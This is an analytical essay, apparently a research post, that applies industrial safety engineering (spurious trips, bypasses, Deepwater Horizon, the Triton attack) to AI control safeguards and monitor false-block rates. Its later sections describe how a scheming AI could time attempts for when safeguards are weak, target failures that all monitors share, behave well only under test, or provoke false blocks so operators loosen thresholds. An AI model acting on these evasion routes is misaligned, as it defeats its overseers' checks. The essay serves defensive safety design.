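In April 2026 NEI proposed abolishing this indicator. Riti (2026) sets out NEI's case in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, objecting that nobody could tie the threshold to core damage frequency and that such thresholds are increasingly out of place in a system meant to be based on risk. Riti adds that the ordinary scram indicator already includes the same events, that NRC inspectors follow up every unplanned scram anyway, and that the indicator's rules are confusing. Four of the eight formal questions about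 the NRC's indicators since 2022 concerned this one.

A threshold can be informative without a risk model behind it, which weakens the objection about risk. The NRC tested the indicator on scrams from 2003 to 2006 that it had separately identified as significant, and the indicator picked up every one for which there was enough information to judge. The 3.0 threshold for ordinary scrams also comes from comparing plants, and that is the indicator Riti relies on and would keep.

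The better argument is that the indicator is redundant, since it adds little if inspectors have already examined each event. That depends on how thorough the inspections are, and changes the NRC adopted in March 2026, together with others already made or proposed, cut routine inspection hours by 38%. The cuts may not affect follow-up after scrams.

At a meeting on April 23, the NRC only acknowledged receiving the proposal, according to Benney's *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (2026). The agency had already replaced a planned review of all the indicators with a case-by-case approach. The status of NEI's proposals was still on the agenda for July 23, according to the NRC's *ROP Bi-Monthly* (2026).

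### An AI limit based on comparable deployments

A regulator that wanted to set an AI limit the way the NRC set its 3.0 would need false-block or usefulness figures from many deployments that do similar work and count errors in the same way. The NRC has comparable figures for reactors. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) counts 95 reactors in the fleet, and all of their owners report scrams using the same formula.

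The figures on AI blocks discussed so far don't form such a dataset. They count different things in different kinds of work, and all concern one product, Anthropic's auto mode. Anthropic could probably assemble something better, since many organisations use that product, but it would need a fair number of them and would have to sort them by type of work. With only 20 deployments, a threshold that 95% of them meet depends entirely on the worst one or two.

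A bigger difficulty is that a low false-block rate may reflect weak safeguards. A reactor's owner can usually reduce scrams through better maintenance without weakening the protection, but an AI operator can reduce false blocks just by raising a monitor's threshold, which more than doubled the misses in the earlier single-monitor example. If most operators chose the looser setting, a limit based on their results would make the more careful operator the outlier.

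The comparison is therefore fair only among deployments that meet the same safety limit, and checking this requires miss rates, which are much harder to measure. The limit would also need frequent revision, because AI developers replace their models every few months and give them longer tasks. Reactors change slowly enough for a threshold from 2000 to remain usable.

### An AI limit based on the harm from interruptions

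The NRC's higher thresholds suggest basing the limit on tolerable harm, as with the hydrocracker's valve. If one in 10,000 halted database migrations corrupts important data, and an organisation tolerates one such loss every ten years, it can allow 1,000 halted migrations a year.

Such a limit can't serve as a general minimum for usefulness. An organisation could stay within its limit of 1,000 halted migrations and still lose so much work that the AI was not worth running. Similarly, a reactor could scram every two weeks and stay below the Red threshold.

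The data would have to include what happened after each interruption. A false-block rate such as Anthropic's doesn't include that, but operators could start recording it, and they would quickly learn how often minor interruptions cause harm. If an AI developer's systems take a million harmless actions a day and the safeguards falsely block 0.4% of them, that is 4,000 blocks a day. After eight days there would be about 30,000 blocks, and if none had caused harm, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 does, provided the blocks were independent and somebody would have noticed the harm.

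Interruptions of consequential work are much rarer. If only one in 1,000 of those blocks halted something like a database migration, collecting 30,000 cases would take about 20 years. With 92 scrams a year and a 4-in-a-million chance of core damage from each, the nuclear industry would have one such accident about every 2,700 years on average, so the NRC relied on models. For the AI tasks that are most dangerous to interrupt, operators too would have to model how a half-finished job could cause harm, then test parts of that model by stopping copies of the job where no real data is at stake.

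## Checking whether too many interruptions make the system less safe

So far, we have treated a false block mostly as lost work, which an operator can weigh against other losses. Ye gives two reasons to think that spurious trips also make a plant more dangerous. Operators who keep seeing a protective function trip without cause may stop trusting it and bypass it. Each trip also forces people to investigate and restart the process, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. If false blocks have the same effects in AI systems, a minimum usefulness is partly a safety requirement, and operators should want one even where the lost work is worth almost nothing.

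Ye offers no data for either claim, and the evidence from elsewhere is uneven.

### Restarting a plant

In a digest on start-ups and shutdowns, the CSB, the US government board that investigates chemical accidents, repeats two well-known figures: process safety incidents are five times more frequent during start-up than in normal operation, and half of all refining incidents happen during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

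Both figures are older than they look. The first comes from a 1995 handbook, which took it from a 1992 list of large losses. The second comes from *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a 2010 article in Chemical Processing by two ExxonMobil engineers, which describes a method for reviewing procedures and cites papers from 1998. The engineers add that a typical plant spends less than 10% of its time in transient operations. If half the incidents happen in a tenth of the time, an hour of transient operation has, on average, nine times as many incidents as an hour of steady running.

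Newer data point the same way. *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses* (Jarvis and Goddard, 2017) examined 100 fires and explosions from 1996 to 2015, each of which cost more than $50 million. By its figures, 47 of them happened during transient operations.

| Transient operation or event | Major losses |
|---|---|
| Start-up | 19 |
| Switching between pieces of equipment | 9 |
| Failure of power, steam or cooling water | 6 |
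| Equipment trip | 2 |
| Planned shutdown | 0 |
| Blockages and other abnormal or infrequent operations | 11 |

Clarke (2022), in *The Hazards of Transient Operations*, reports that 63% of losses from operational failures happened during transient operations. Clarke took this percentage from the earlier analysis of the same 100 losses, so it isn't independent confirmation.

None of these figures is specific to spurious trips. Only two of the 100 losses began with an equipment trip. Some of the 19 start-ups may have followed a spurious trip, but Jarvis and Goddard describe the typical case as a planned start-up, which can also follow maintenance. CSB (2005) reported that only three of the 38 serious incidents it had investigated involved the start-up of a continuous process, although those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170.

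The effect of spurious trips on safety therefore depends on how often they happen. If a restart takes 72 hours and each hour is nine times as dangerous as normal, the restart carries as much risk as 27 days of steady running. One spurious trip in five years would add about 1% to the accident risk of a plant that otherwise ran steadily, while one a month would add nearly 80%.

Restarts can also change which design is safer. In the earlier comparison of sensors, 2oo3 voting had 0.083 fewer spurious trips a year than 1oo2, but its PFD was 0.00017 higher. With one demand every ten years, the higher PFD means 0.000017 more accidents a year. The 2oo3 design is safer overall if more than one restart in 5,000 leads to an equally serious accident. We can't tell from the loss data whether restarts are that dangerous, because the data include the number of accidents but not the number of restarts.

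Fewer trips could, however, make each remaining restart more dangerous. The ExxonMobil engineers observe that as plants become more reliable, their operators get less practice at anything except steady running. Clarke's remedy is to practise on simulators and in drills, which is better than keeping the trips.

### Stopping an AI halfway

A plant can also become dangerous while it is stopped. In 2002, First Chemical Corporation in Mississippi shut down a distillation column and left 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical inside. Steam leaked through closed valves and heated the chemical. Five weeks after the shutdown, the column exploded and injured three workers.

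CSB's *Management of Change* describes a refinery that lost power while filling a drum with hot, tarry oil. The power came back after two hours, but the steam supply took another ten. By then the oil in the pipe had begun to solidify, and the operators couldn't get steam into the drum by the normal route. The usual procedure no longer worked for the half-finished batch.

An interrupted AI can leave similar hazards behind. It might have switched off an old system but not yet started the new one, or given somebody extra access for a job and not yet removed it. Whoever takes over may not know which steps are complete, and a weaker trusted model might repeat or skip one.

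How much the harm from false blocks matters depends on how often the safeguard prevents something worse. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a safeguard catches 89% of harmful actions and falsely blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it stops 89 harmful ones and makes about 4,000 false blocks. The false blocks would cancel the benefit only if one in 45 did as much damage as a typical harmful action. That seems unlikely for ordinary programming, where a false block usually leads to a retry. But if only one action in a million were harmful, the benefit would be canceled if one false block in 4,500 did that much damage.

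For tasks that are dangerous to interrupt, an AI operator could borrow a method from ExxonMobil. A team there goes through a start-up procedure in order, asks whether an error in each group of steps could have serious consequences, and examines the risky ones individually. The AI operator could ask what state a job would be in if it stopped after each step. If stopping at some step would leave the job in a bad state, the safeguards could check the whole plan before the job starts, or the job could include a tested way to undo what it has done. Either would reduce the danger without permitting more misses.

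### Why plants bypass their protection

Ye's other argument has two links: spurious trips lead people to bypass a safety function, and bypassed functions lead to accidents.

There is good evidence that bypasses contribute to accidents. In 19 of the 100 losses that Jarvis and Goddard studied, a safety-critical device that was out of action contributed to the loss. Poor testing or maintenance accounted for 13 of these, and in the other six somebody had deliberately bypassed or disabled the device. *An Interlock Bypass Bites Again* (2025), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes an example at a Dutch refinery in 2017. Operators had bypassed the function that should have shut off a furnace's burners when flow through the furnace stopped. The tubes overheated and burst, over 100 tonnes of flammable liquid burned, and the unit was down for about a year.

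The link from spurious trips to bypasses is weaker. Jarvis and Goddard blame design faults and maintenance problems, such as a lack of spare parts, which can leave a bypass as the only way to keep a plant running. Such problems may also cause spurious trips, but Jarvis and Goddard don't count how often they did. AIChE's *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional* describes another site, where staff habitually bypassed safeguards because the material tended to solidify if it stopped moving. Staff would have had that motive even if every trip had been justified.

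### The general alarm on the Deepwater Horizon

The best-known case that does involve false alarms is the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig off Louisiana. Gas from the well ignited on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers, and the rig sank two days later.

Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told investigators that July that the general alarm had been "inhibited". Sensors still reported to a control panel, but no alarm would sound across the rig. The Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010) reports that Williams said he had discovered this about a year before he testified. He was told that managers didn't want false alarms waking people at 3 a.m. He complained repeatedly, the last time three days before the explosion. WBUR's *Worker* (2010) reports that he thought a fully working system would probably have sounded an alarm before the explosion.

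Transocean, which owned the rig, disputed this. It released statements from crew members who had heard alarms, and part of an April inspection report that found no gas detectors inhibited, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*.

The official investigation largely agreed with Williams. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) concludes that a number of gas detectors were bypassed or inoperable. But it relies on the account of Williams, the chief electronics technician, for the reason, so it does not independently confirm the 3 a.m. explanation in the newspaper reports.

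It is also unclear how much difference the inhibited alarm made. Several gas alarms did reach the bridge, but nobody there used the emergency shutdown to stop the engines, a likely source of ignition. The Coast Guard found that the bridge crew had no training or procedures for deciding when to use it. The rig's procedures also required the crew to sound the general alarm by hand after two detectors had activated, but they failed to do so. The 11 people who died were last seen on or near the drill floor or in the mud pits, and the drilling crew already knew that the well was out of control.

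The crew had also bypassed an automatic system for cutting electrical power if the ventilation safeguards failed. The chief electrician had heard that it had been bypassed for five years and that the whole fleet did the same. In its summary, the Coast Guard blames Transocean's poor safety management and culture in general, and doesn't attribute this bypass to false alarms.

The gas detectors were not set to stop the engines automatically. An automatic shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine area. But the rig used its engines to hold its position above the well, and a loss of power in 2008 had put its position at risk. A false engine shutdown would therefore have been dangerous in itself, like a needless opening of the hydrocracker's valve.

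### How people respond to false alarms

Experiments can isolate the effect of false alarms better than accident reports can. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) describes an experiment in which 138 students worked on a task while alarms went off. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, so when a quarter were true they responded to roughly a quarter. The other 10% responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

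Matching is a poor strategy when missing a true alarm can cause serious harm. Someone who can't tell which alarms are true and answers a quarter of them will ignore three-quarters of the real dangers.

Suppose the people reviewing an AI monitor's flags behave this way, and one action in 100 is harmful. The next table shows the results for the thresholds from the earlier single-monitor example.

| False flags | Monitor's misses | Share of flags that are true | Harmful actions stopped after review |
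|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 60% | 93% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 84% | 45% |
| 1% | 20% | 45% | 36% |
| 2% | 13% | 31% | 27% |
| 5% | 6% | 16% | 15% |

Moving from the second row to the last makes the monitor far more sensitive, but the system as a whole stops only a third as many harmful actions. This is the strongest reason to think that limiting false alarms could be a safety measure. It applies only where a person decides what to do about a flag, not where a safeguard blocks automatically, because the effect comes from people tiring of false alarms.

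The table probably exaggerates the effect, since a reviewer can usually read the flagged action instead of guessing. But it is too optimistic in another respect, because if only one action in 10,000 were harmful, just 5% of the flags would be true even at the 0.1% setting, and matching would leave almost everything unreviewed.

Other experiments give mixed results. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared 15 care providers using default settings on patient monitors with 15 whose alarm thresholds suited the patient's condition. The second group had fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them. But in a driving experiment, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings. The same paper cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally at different false-alarm rates. People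 often respond less as false alarms increase, but we shouldn't expect the exact matching that the students showed.

### Anthropic's test of human approval

The most direct evidence about AI comes from a comparison of auto mode and human approval that Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were joining a coding study and knew it was an evaluation, but not what it measured. As they worked, Claude Code asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect.

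The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

People caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to just 89.6%, while interrupting the user constantly.

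The testers also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits the idea that interruptions wear out the people who respond to them. But reducing interruptions would achieve little here, because even fresh reviewers missed about five dangerous commands out of six.

Real users seem to behave similarly. They approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents, which may be because plans come up less often or because they give people more to disagree with. At some point, 62% of users have bypassed permissions or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards turning off checks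 in these ways.

Anthropic is assessing its own product and chose the commands and conditions. The testers had no code of their own to lose in the artificial environment, which may have made them careless. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the 89% figure can't be used to predict results on harder cases. On Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped.

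Among sessions from real use that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these problems probably don't reverse its direction, though an independent test on people's own projects could easily find a smaller gap.

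### When blocks hand control back to a person

When auto mode reaches its limit of three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This is a sensible way to get a stuck task moving, but according to Anthropic's figures, it replaces a stronger check with a weaker one. Could false blocks alone make the system less safe?

If false blocks were independent and affected 0.4% of actions, they would rarely trigger manual approval. Reaching 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 actions on average, and three in a row would be even rarer. With the clustering assumed earlier, where each retry has a 50% chance of another false block, about one in ten 100-action tasks would reach three in a row. If manual approval then lasted for the rest of the task, it would cover about 5% of all actions, and the share of dangerous commands caught would drop from 89% to 85%. If the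 classifier falsely blocked 2% of actions instead, manual approval would cover 21% of actions and the share caught would be 73%.

A stricter classifier could therefore catch fewer dangerous commands overall. But the figures are based on worst-case assumptions about the fallback. If auto mode resumed after one approval, the loss would be much smaller. A person who sees a request only after several blocks may also look at it more carefully than someone on their fiftieth request. An unattended session ends without handing over to a weaker check.

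Users who switch the safeguard off altogether could do more damage. If a stricter version caught 95% of dangerous commands but led users to do a tenth of their work in a mode with no checks, it would catch 85.5% overall. That is less than the 89% the current version catches if nobody bypasses it.

### Making bypasses difficult

An operator can respond to this pressure by controlling bypasses, without promising any level of usefulness. *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Hauge and Lundteigen, 2008) recommends written rules for when operators may bypass a function, how they set, remove and log the bypass, and how they tell the next shift about it. Its data collection scheme tracks any bypass that lasts more than eight hours. AIChE describes permits that require a hazard review and an authorised person's approval, and timers that limit how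 long a bypass lasts.

Deshpande stresses in *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management* that each function has a maximum time it can safely spend in bypass. The function with a PFD of 0.0025 is in SIL 2, which allows a PFD of up to 0.01. The difference is 0.0075 of a year, which leaves roughly 66 hours for bypass. Bypassing the function for eight hours every month would take 96 hours a year and put it in SIL 1. This assumes that demands are no more likely during a bypass than at other times, which is optimistic if operators use bypasses mainly at start-up.

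An AI operator could adopt most of this directly. It could require a second person's approval to switch off a safeguard, limit the switch-off to one task and make it expire automatically. It could also measure the share of actions that ran unchecked and include those actions in the miss rate. Auto mode already closes one loophole: it ignores users' standing permissions when they are broad enough to let almost any command run.

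Such controls can fail too. At a plastics plant in Illinois in 2004, a worker apparently mistook one reactor for another and bypassed the interlock that kept its bottom valve shut. The resulting explosion killed five people. The rules required a supervisor to authorise the bypass, but the bypass hoses were easy to connect, and the plant's owner, Formosa Plastics, had removed a position whose duties included overseeing the bypass. Deshpande warns that bypasses are hard to manage where the culture puts production first. A company that won't tolerate lost output is also unlikely to enforce bypass rules that reduce output, so reducing false blocks and controlling bypasses work better together.

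Bypass rules such as a permit system can stop a programmer from switching off the approval requests, but they can't make the programmer read them. The remedy is to limit how many requests each person gets or to let an automatic check handle the routine ones. Industrial plants offer a precedent, since Hauge and Lundteigen give a high number of false alarms that stresses control-room staff as one reason to modify a safety system.

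Such a limit is different from a minimum usefulness. Suppose the untrusted model succeeds on 80% of tasks and the trusted model on 50%. System A never interrupts anyone but needlessly hands 15% of tasks to the trusted model, so its usefulness is 75.5%. System B asks a person to approve 100 actions in every task, gets nearly all of them approved, and completes close to 80% of tasks. A minimum of 77% would reject A and accept B, although B's reviewers would soon be catching only about one in 20 dangerous commands.

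## Checking which assumptions fail when the AI may act strategically

Most of the calculations so far have treated a miss as an accident, in which a valve sticks or a classifier misjudges a command and harm follows by bad luck. AI control, however, is meant for cases where the AI may be looking for something its safeguards will miss.

If the AI may act strategically, five assumptions behind the probability of failure on demand (PFD) and the spurious trip rate (STR) need checking: demands arise independently of the safeguard, failure rates are stable and can be estimated from records, tests represent real demands, shared failures are accidental, and a known safe state exists.

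### Random faults, design faults and attacks

Even in a plant, the PFD doesn't cover everything that can go wrong. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, explains that IEC 61511 separates two kinds of failure by cause. A random hardware failure comes from a process such as corrosion or fatigue and happens at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure comes from an existing fault, such as a software bug, and happens whenever its trigger conditions occur. For example, a smoke detector in the wrong place may never detect smoke even though nothing in it is broken, and replacing it with a new one in the same place wouldn't help.

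Engineers assign rates to random failures, but in practice these rates also include many systematic failures, because people rarely find and remove every cause. Lundteigen compares two figures for pressure transmitters. One manufacturer gives 0.032 to 0.041 hidden dangerous failures per million hours for its own model, while a Norwegian handbook based on operating experience gives 2.0 for pressure transmitters in general, 48 to 63 times as many. One reason for the gap is that manufacturers often leave out failures caused by installation and use. With yearly tests, a rate of 0.04 gives a PFD of 0.00018, which is SIL 3, and a rate of 2.0 gives 0.0088, near the weak end of SIL 2.

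Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are all systematic. Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that developers of safety software follow stricter design and checking methods as the required SIL rises, rather than trying to measure a random failure rate. A program's SIL therefore mainly describes how carefully they built it.

Khlaaf sees two obstacles to doing this for AI. First, nobody can quantify an AI model's failures as engineers do for control equipment, so it is hard to set a tolerable risk for each hazard. Second, the methods that build confidence in ordinary software, such as mathematically proving that a program meets its specification, don't apply to a trained model, because its design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

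The second obstacle remains. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) uses a scheme that sorts AI for safety systems into three classes. Class III covers AI that developers cannot build and review with existing techniques, and a general-purpose language model acting as a monitor would probably belong there. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), however, suggests that SIL-like standards for the most advanced AI could be worth developing despite long-standing reservations about SILs. Such a standard could certify that a developer had built and tested a monitor carefully, but an operator would still not know how many harmful actions the monitor misses.

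A software fault has a failure rate of a kind, which depends on how people use the program. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a classic study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. A developer serving honest users should therefore fix the common fault first and may never fix the rare ones. This policy works poorly against an attacker, who can trigger a rare fault on the day they find it.

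Functional safety deals with attackers separately. *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016* quotes two requirements that the 2016 edition added, neither of which involves a failure rate. Owners must carry out a security risk assessment to find the safety system's vulnerabilities, and the design must be resilient against the risks they identify.

AI control has features of both safety and security. Khlaaf defines safety as protecting the surroundings from the system, and security as protecting the system from hostile surroundings. An untrusted model endangers its surroundings, as in safety, but it may do so deliberately, as in security. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the fields by method. Security requires an analysis of a malicious actor, while researchers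 can study reliability and safety under benign conditions. By that test, deliberate misses call for a security assessment, and most false blocks are an ordinary reliability problem.

### Demands that depend on the safeguard

If demands arrive at random, once every ten years on average, the pressure function described earlier, with a PFD of 0.0025, fails to meet a demand about once in 4,000 years. If instead one demand in ten arrives when the function is out of order, and the rest still arrive at random, it fails on just over 10% of demands, or about once in 98 years. The PFD is still 0.0025, but it now understates the chance of failing on a demand by a factor of about 40.

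An AI could wait to act until a safeguard is weak, if it knew when that was, whereas pressure in a pipe can't wait for a valve to stick. How badly this assumption fails depends on what the AI can find out. If it can't tell when the safeguards are weak, the timing of its attempts is effectively random and the calculation still holds. Keeping information about the safeguards from the AI helps, but an operator would have to show, with evidence other than failure rates, that the AI doesn't have it.

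### Failure rates taken from records

Failure rates in plants aren't perfectly stable either, since mechanical parts wear out. Lundteigen proposes to keep updating the rate from experience. In one of her examples, a plant finds one hidden fault among 35 valves in three years, or about 1.1 per million hours. If earlier evidence suggested a rate of 2.0, combining the two gives about 1.7. Time without faults is evidence that a valve is reliable, because a worse valve would probably have failed by then.

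A clean record is much weaker evidence about an AI that might be waiting for a chance to do harm. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would do harm given a good enough opportunity, and a 90% chance that it never would. If no such opportunity has come in the first million tasks, the model will have behaved well either way, so the developer should still think the chance is 10%.

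Records also go out of date. Zhao ties any reliability claim to a particular version of the service, which includes the model, its standing instructions, its filters and the rules for routing requests. A change to any of them can invalidate the earlier evidence even if the AI is entirely honest, so the problem affects false blocks as much as misses. Unlike with misses, though, an operator can collect a new sample of false blocks within days.

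### Tests that stand in for real demands

A valve that closes in a realistic test will probably close in an emergency, but an AI that can tell a test from real work may behave well only in the test. Control evaluations avoid part of this problem because the test team has already prepared the model to attempt harm. However, the staged attempts may not resemble the ones a misbehaving AI would make.

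According to Zhao, tests yield a probability of failure on demand (PFD) only if the test cases arise as often as they do in real use. A team that deliberately looks for failures can still estimate the PFD, but only by reweighting its results to match real use. Suppose a team stages 50 easy attempts and 50 hard ones, and a monitor misses one of the easy attempts and 20 of the hard ones. The monitor's estimated overall miss rate then depends on the mix of easy and hard attempts the team assumes for real use.

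| Share of real attempts that are hard | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.8% |
| 50%, as in the test | 21% |
| 100% | 40% |

Engineers can estimate such a mix for a plant from its history and how the process works. Nobody has a comparable history of an AI's deliberate attempts at harm, and the mix might change as soon as the operator improves the safeguards. General reliability scores don't replace that history. Rabanser and colleagues, for instance, measured agents under natural variation and incidental faults but excluded adversarial attacks.

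### Failures that several safeguards share

The beta factor, the share of failures that affect every channel at once, also assumes that chance determines which failures occur. In the earlier example of three AI monitors with two-of-three voting, each monitor missed 20% of harmful actions, half of their errors were shared, and together they missed 15%. But 10% of harmful actions got past all three monitors for a shared reason. If an AI attempted only those actions, the monitors would miss every one, even if the operator had measured the 15% correctly.

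Comparing the monitors with each other won't expose a weakness they share. Zhao similarly points out that agreement among AI judges can't reveal a bias they all have, so the assessor needs cases in which the right answer is known independently.

Plants reduce shared failures by using different technologies. Lundteigen suggests backing up an electronic pressure function with a mechanical relief valve, which works without the electronics. For an AI, limiting which systems the model can reach plays a similar role, because the limit doesn't depend on a monitor's judgement. This limit reduces usefulness if some harmless tasks need the blocked access, but the operator can count those tasks.

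### A safe state to fall back on

Engineers use the safe state to replace a bad error with a milder one. For example, the shutdown valves trip the plant when they lose air pressure. An AI operator can do the same by stopping work whenever a monitor fails to respond. If the monitor is down 1% of the time, the operator loses 1% of working time, but every action is still checked.

This is only an improvement if stopping is safe, which it may not be when a database job is half finished. The hydrogen framework describes a supervisor function that restricts the AI to a safe subset of its possible actions. That is practical for an AI with a narrow job, but nobody could list all the safe actions of a general-purpose agent. Khlaaf proposes assessing AI within an operational design domain, the specific conditions in which it is meant to work, because assessing a general model for every possible use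 is intractable. An operator who followed this advice could give the untrusted model only jobs that are safe to interrupt, so the safe state is the easiest of the five assumptions to restore.

### Two shutdowns at a Saudi plant

In 2017, intruders attacked the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. An indictment described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that they installed malicious software, known as Triton, designed to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. No court has tested these allegations. The software instead caused a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down twice. Both shutdowns were spurious trips by the usual definition, because the process wasn't in a dangerous condition.

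The first shutdown came in June. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the attack, later said that the equipment's vendor, Schneider Electric, had blamed it on a mechanical failure, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). The plant restarted, and the intruders remained in its network for another two months, until the second shutdown, on August 7, led to their discovery. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) quotes Gutmanis calling the first shutdown "a missed opportunity".

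Schneider gave Dark Reading a different account, in which the plant suspected a problem with its controllers and sent Schneider the main processors from one system. Their memory had been cleared when they lost power. Schneider tested them, found no fault and sent them back. The two accounts conflict over the diagnosis, but in both, people looked for an equipment fault in June and nobody recognised an attack. Schneider's version arguably contains the clearer warning, because if a function trips without a demand and the equipment turns out to be sound, the trip is still unexplained, even if it is labelled spurious.

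A limit on spurious trips can make such a warning easier to overlook. If the plant was allowed one trip in ten years, the June shutdown could have counted as that trip and stayed within the limit. How much the second shutdown stood out would depend on how often the plant normally tripped. At one trip in ten years, the chance of another within two months is about 1.7%, so a second trip is suspicious in itself. At four trips a year, as in the earlier example of 40 functions, the chance is 49%, so a second trip would seem normal.

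The number of trips an owner can tolerate is therefore a poor guide to how many it can leave uninvestigated. American nuclear inspectors follow up every unplanned scram, even at a reactor far below its threshold. The calculated PFD of the Saudi safety system would have been the same before and after the intrusion, so it would not have helped either. StJohn-Green (2019), in *If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe*, concludes more generally that without security measures an attack can invalidate a plant's safety argument.

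AI operators can't investigate every block the way inspectors investigate every scram. If one real attempt were among the 4,000 false blocks a day in the earlier example, a reviewer who examined 100 blocks at random would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing it. Reviewing the blocks with the most serious potential consequences first would improve the odds. Operators should also record unreviewed blocks as unexplained rather than false, so that a real attempt isn't counted as a false block in the usefulness figures.

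### Why false blocks are easier to estimate

The same five assumptions cause far less trouble when an operator wants to know how often the safeguards stop harmless work.

| Assumption | For misses | For false blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Demands arise independently of the safeguard | Fails if the AI can pick its moment | Hardly matters, because users decide when harmless work arrives |
| Records give a stable rate | Unnoticed misses are absent, and a clean record proves little | Recent records contain many cases, and the operator can recount after a change |
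| Tests represent real demands | Staged attempts may differ from the AI's own | Ordinary work can itself be the sample |
| Shared failures are accidental | The AI may concentrate on what all the monitors miss | Shared errors are already in the count of blocked tasks |
| A safe state exists | Stopping may come too late or cause harm | The operator can measure what each stop costs |

An operator can therefore borrow more from how plants limit spurious trips than from how they calculate the probability of failure on demand (PFD). Counting false blocks in ordinary use nearly meets Zhao's conditions for estimating a rate from a sample, as long as reviewers can tell which blocks were false.

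The result and the success rate still apply only to the kind of work in the sample. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. The success rate would be 84% for a user with 80% of their questions of the first kind and 20% of the second, and 62% if those proportions were reversed.

### How the AI can affect its own false-block rate

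Harmless work arrives when users request it, but the AI chooses how to do it. A transmitter can affect its spurious trips only by breaking, whereas a misbehaving AI could raise or lower the number of false blocks by doing harmless tasks in ways that look more or less suspicious. It could also do the work badly, which would lower the success rate without any block.

The danger is that the AI could get the operator to weaken the safeguards without doing anything harmful. If false blocks push usefulness below the minimum, the operator may raise the monitor's threshold from the setting that flags 1% of ordinary harmless actions to the one that flags 0.1%. In the earlier single-monitor example, this raises misses from 20% to 47%.

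One check is to run the trusted model on the same harmless tasks. If the untrusted model sets off the monitor five times as often as the trusted one, the reason may be innocent, such as a more capable model taking more complicated steps. But the operator should find the reason before changing the threshold.

### When either model changes

The usefulness figure can also shift without any misbehaviour. In the running example, a minimum of 77% allows the safeguards to hand over 10% of tasks needlessly, but after an upgrade it allows them to hand over a much larger share.

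| Untrusted model | Trusted model | Needless handovers allowed by a 77% minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 50% | 32.5% |

Each handover loses less usefulness when the trusted model is better, so it is reasonable to allow more of them. A better untrusted model increases that loss, and in that case the old minimum lets the operator waste most of the improvement.

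Setting the minimum as a share of the gain over the fallback solves this problem, because keeping 90% of the gain always means handing over at most 10% of tasks, if those tasks are typical. But this measure exaggerates small losses when the two models perform similarly. Suppose the safeguards also lower performance by two percentage points, for example because some tasks run out of time. That is 7% of the original 30-point gain. If the trusted model improves to 70%, the gain shrinks to 10 points and the same loss is 20% of it, so the system fails the requirement even though the safeguards are no worse.

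A plant rarely has this problem, because replacing an instrument doesn't change its planned output. An AI operator would have to measure both the trusted and untrusted models again each time either was replaced, and decide whether the old minimum still makes sense. If the trusted model caught up completely, there would be no gain left to protect and no reason to run the untrusted one.

### Using the worst case from adversarial testing

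A developer might reply that the PFD isn't needed. A skilled test team can try many ways of causing harm, and the developer can then plan for the highest miss rate the team achieves. This is a better reply than it may seem, because it removes the need to know the mix of real attempts. If *m<sub>i</sub>* is the miss rate for attempts of kind *i*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the share of attempts of that kind, then

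$$\sum_i w_i m_i \le \max_i m_i$$

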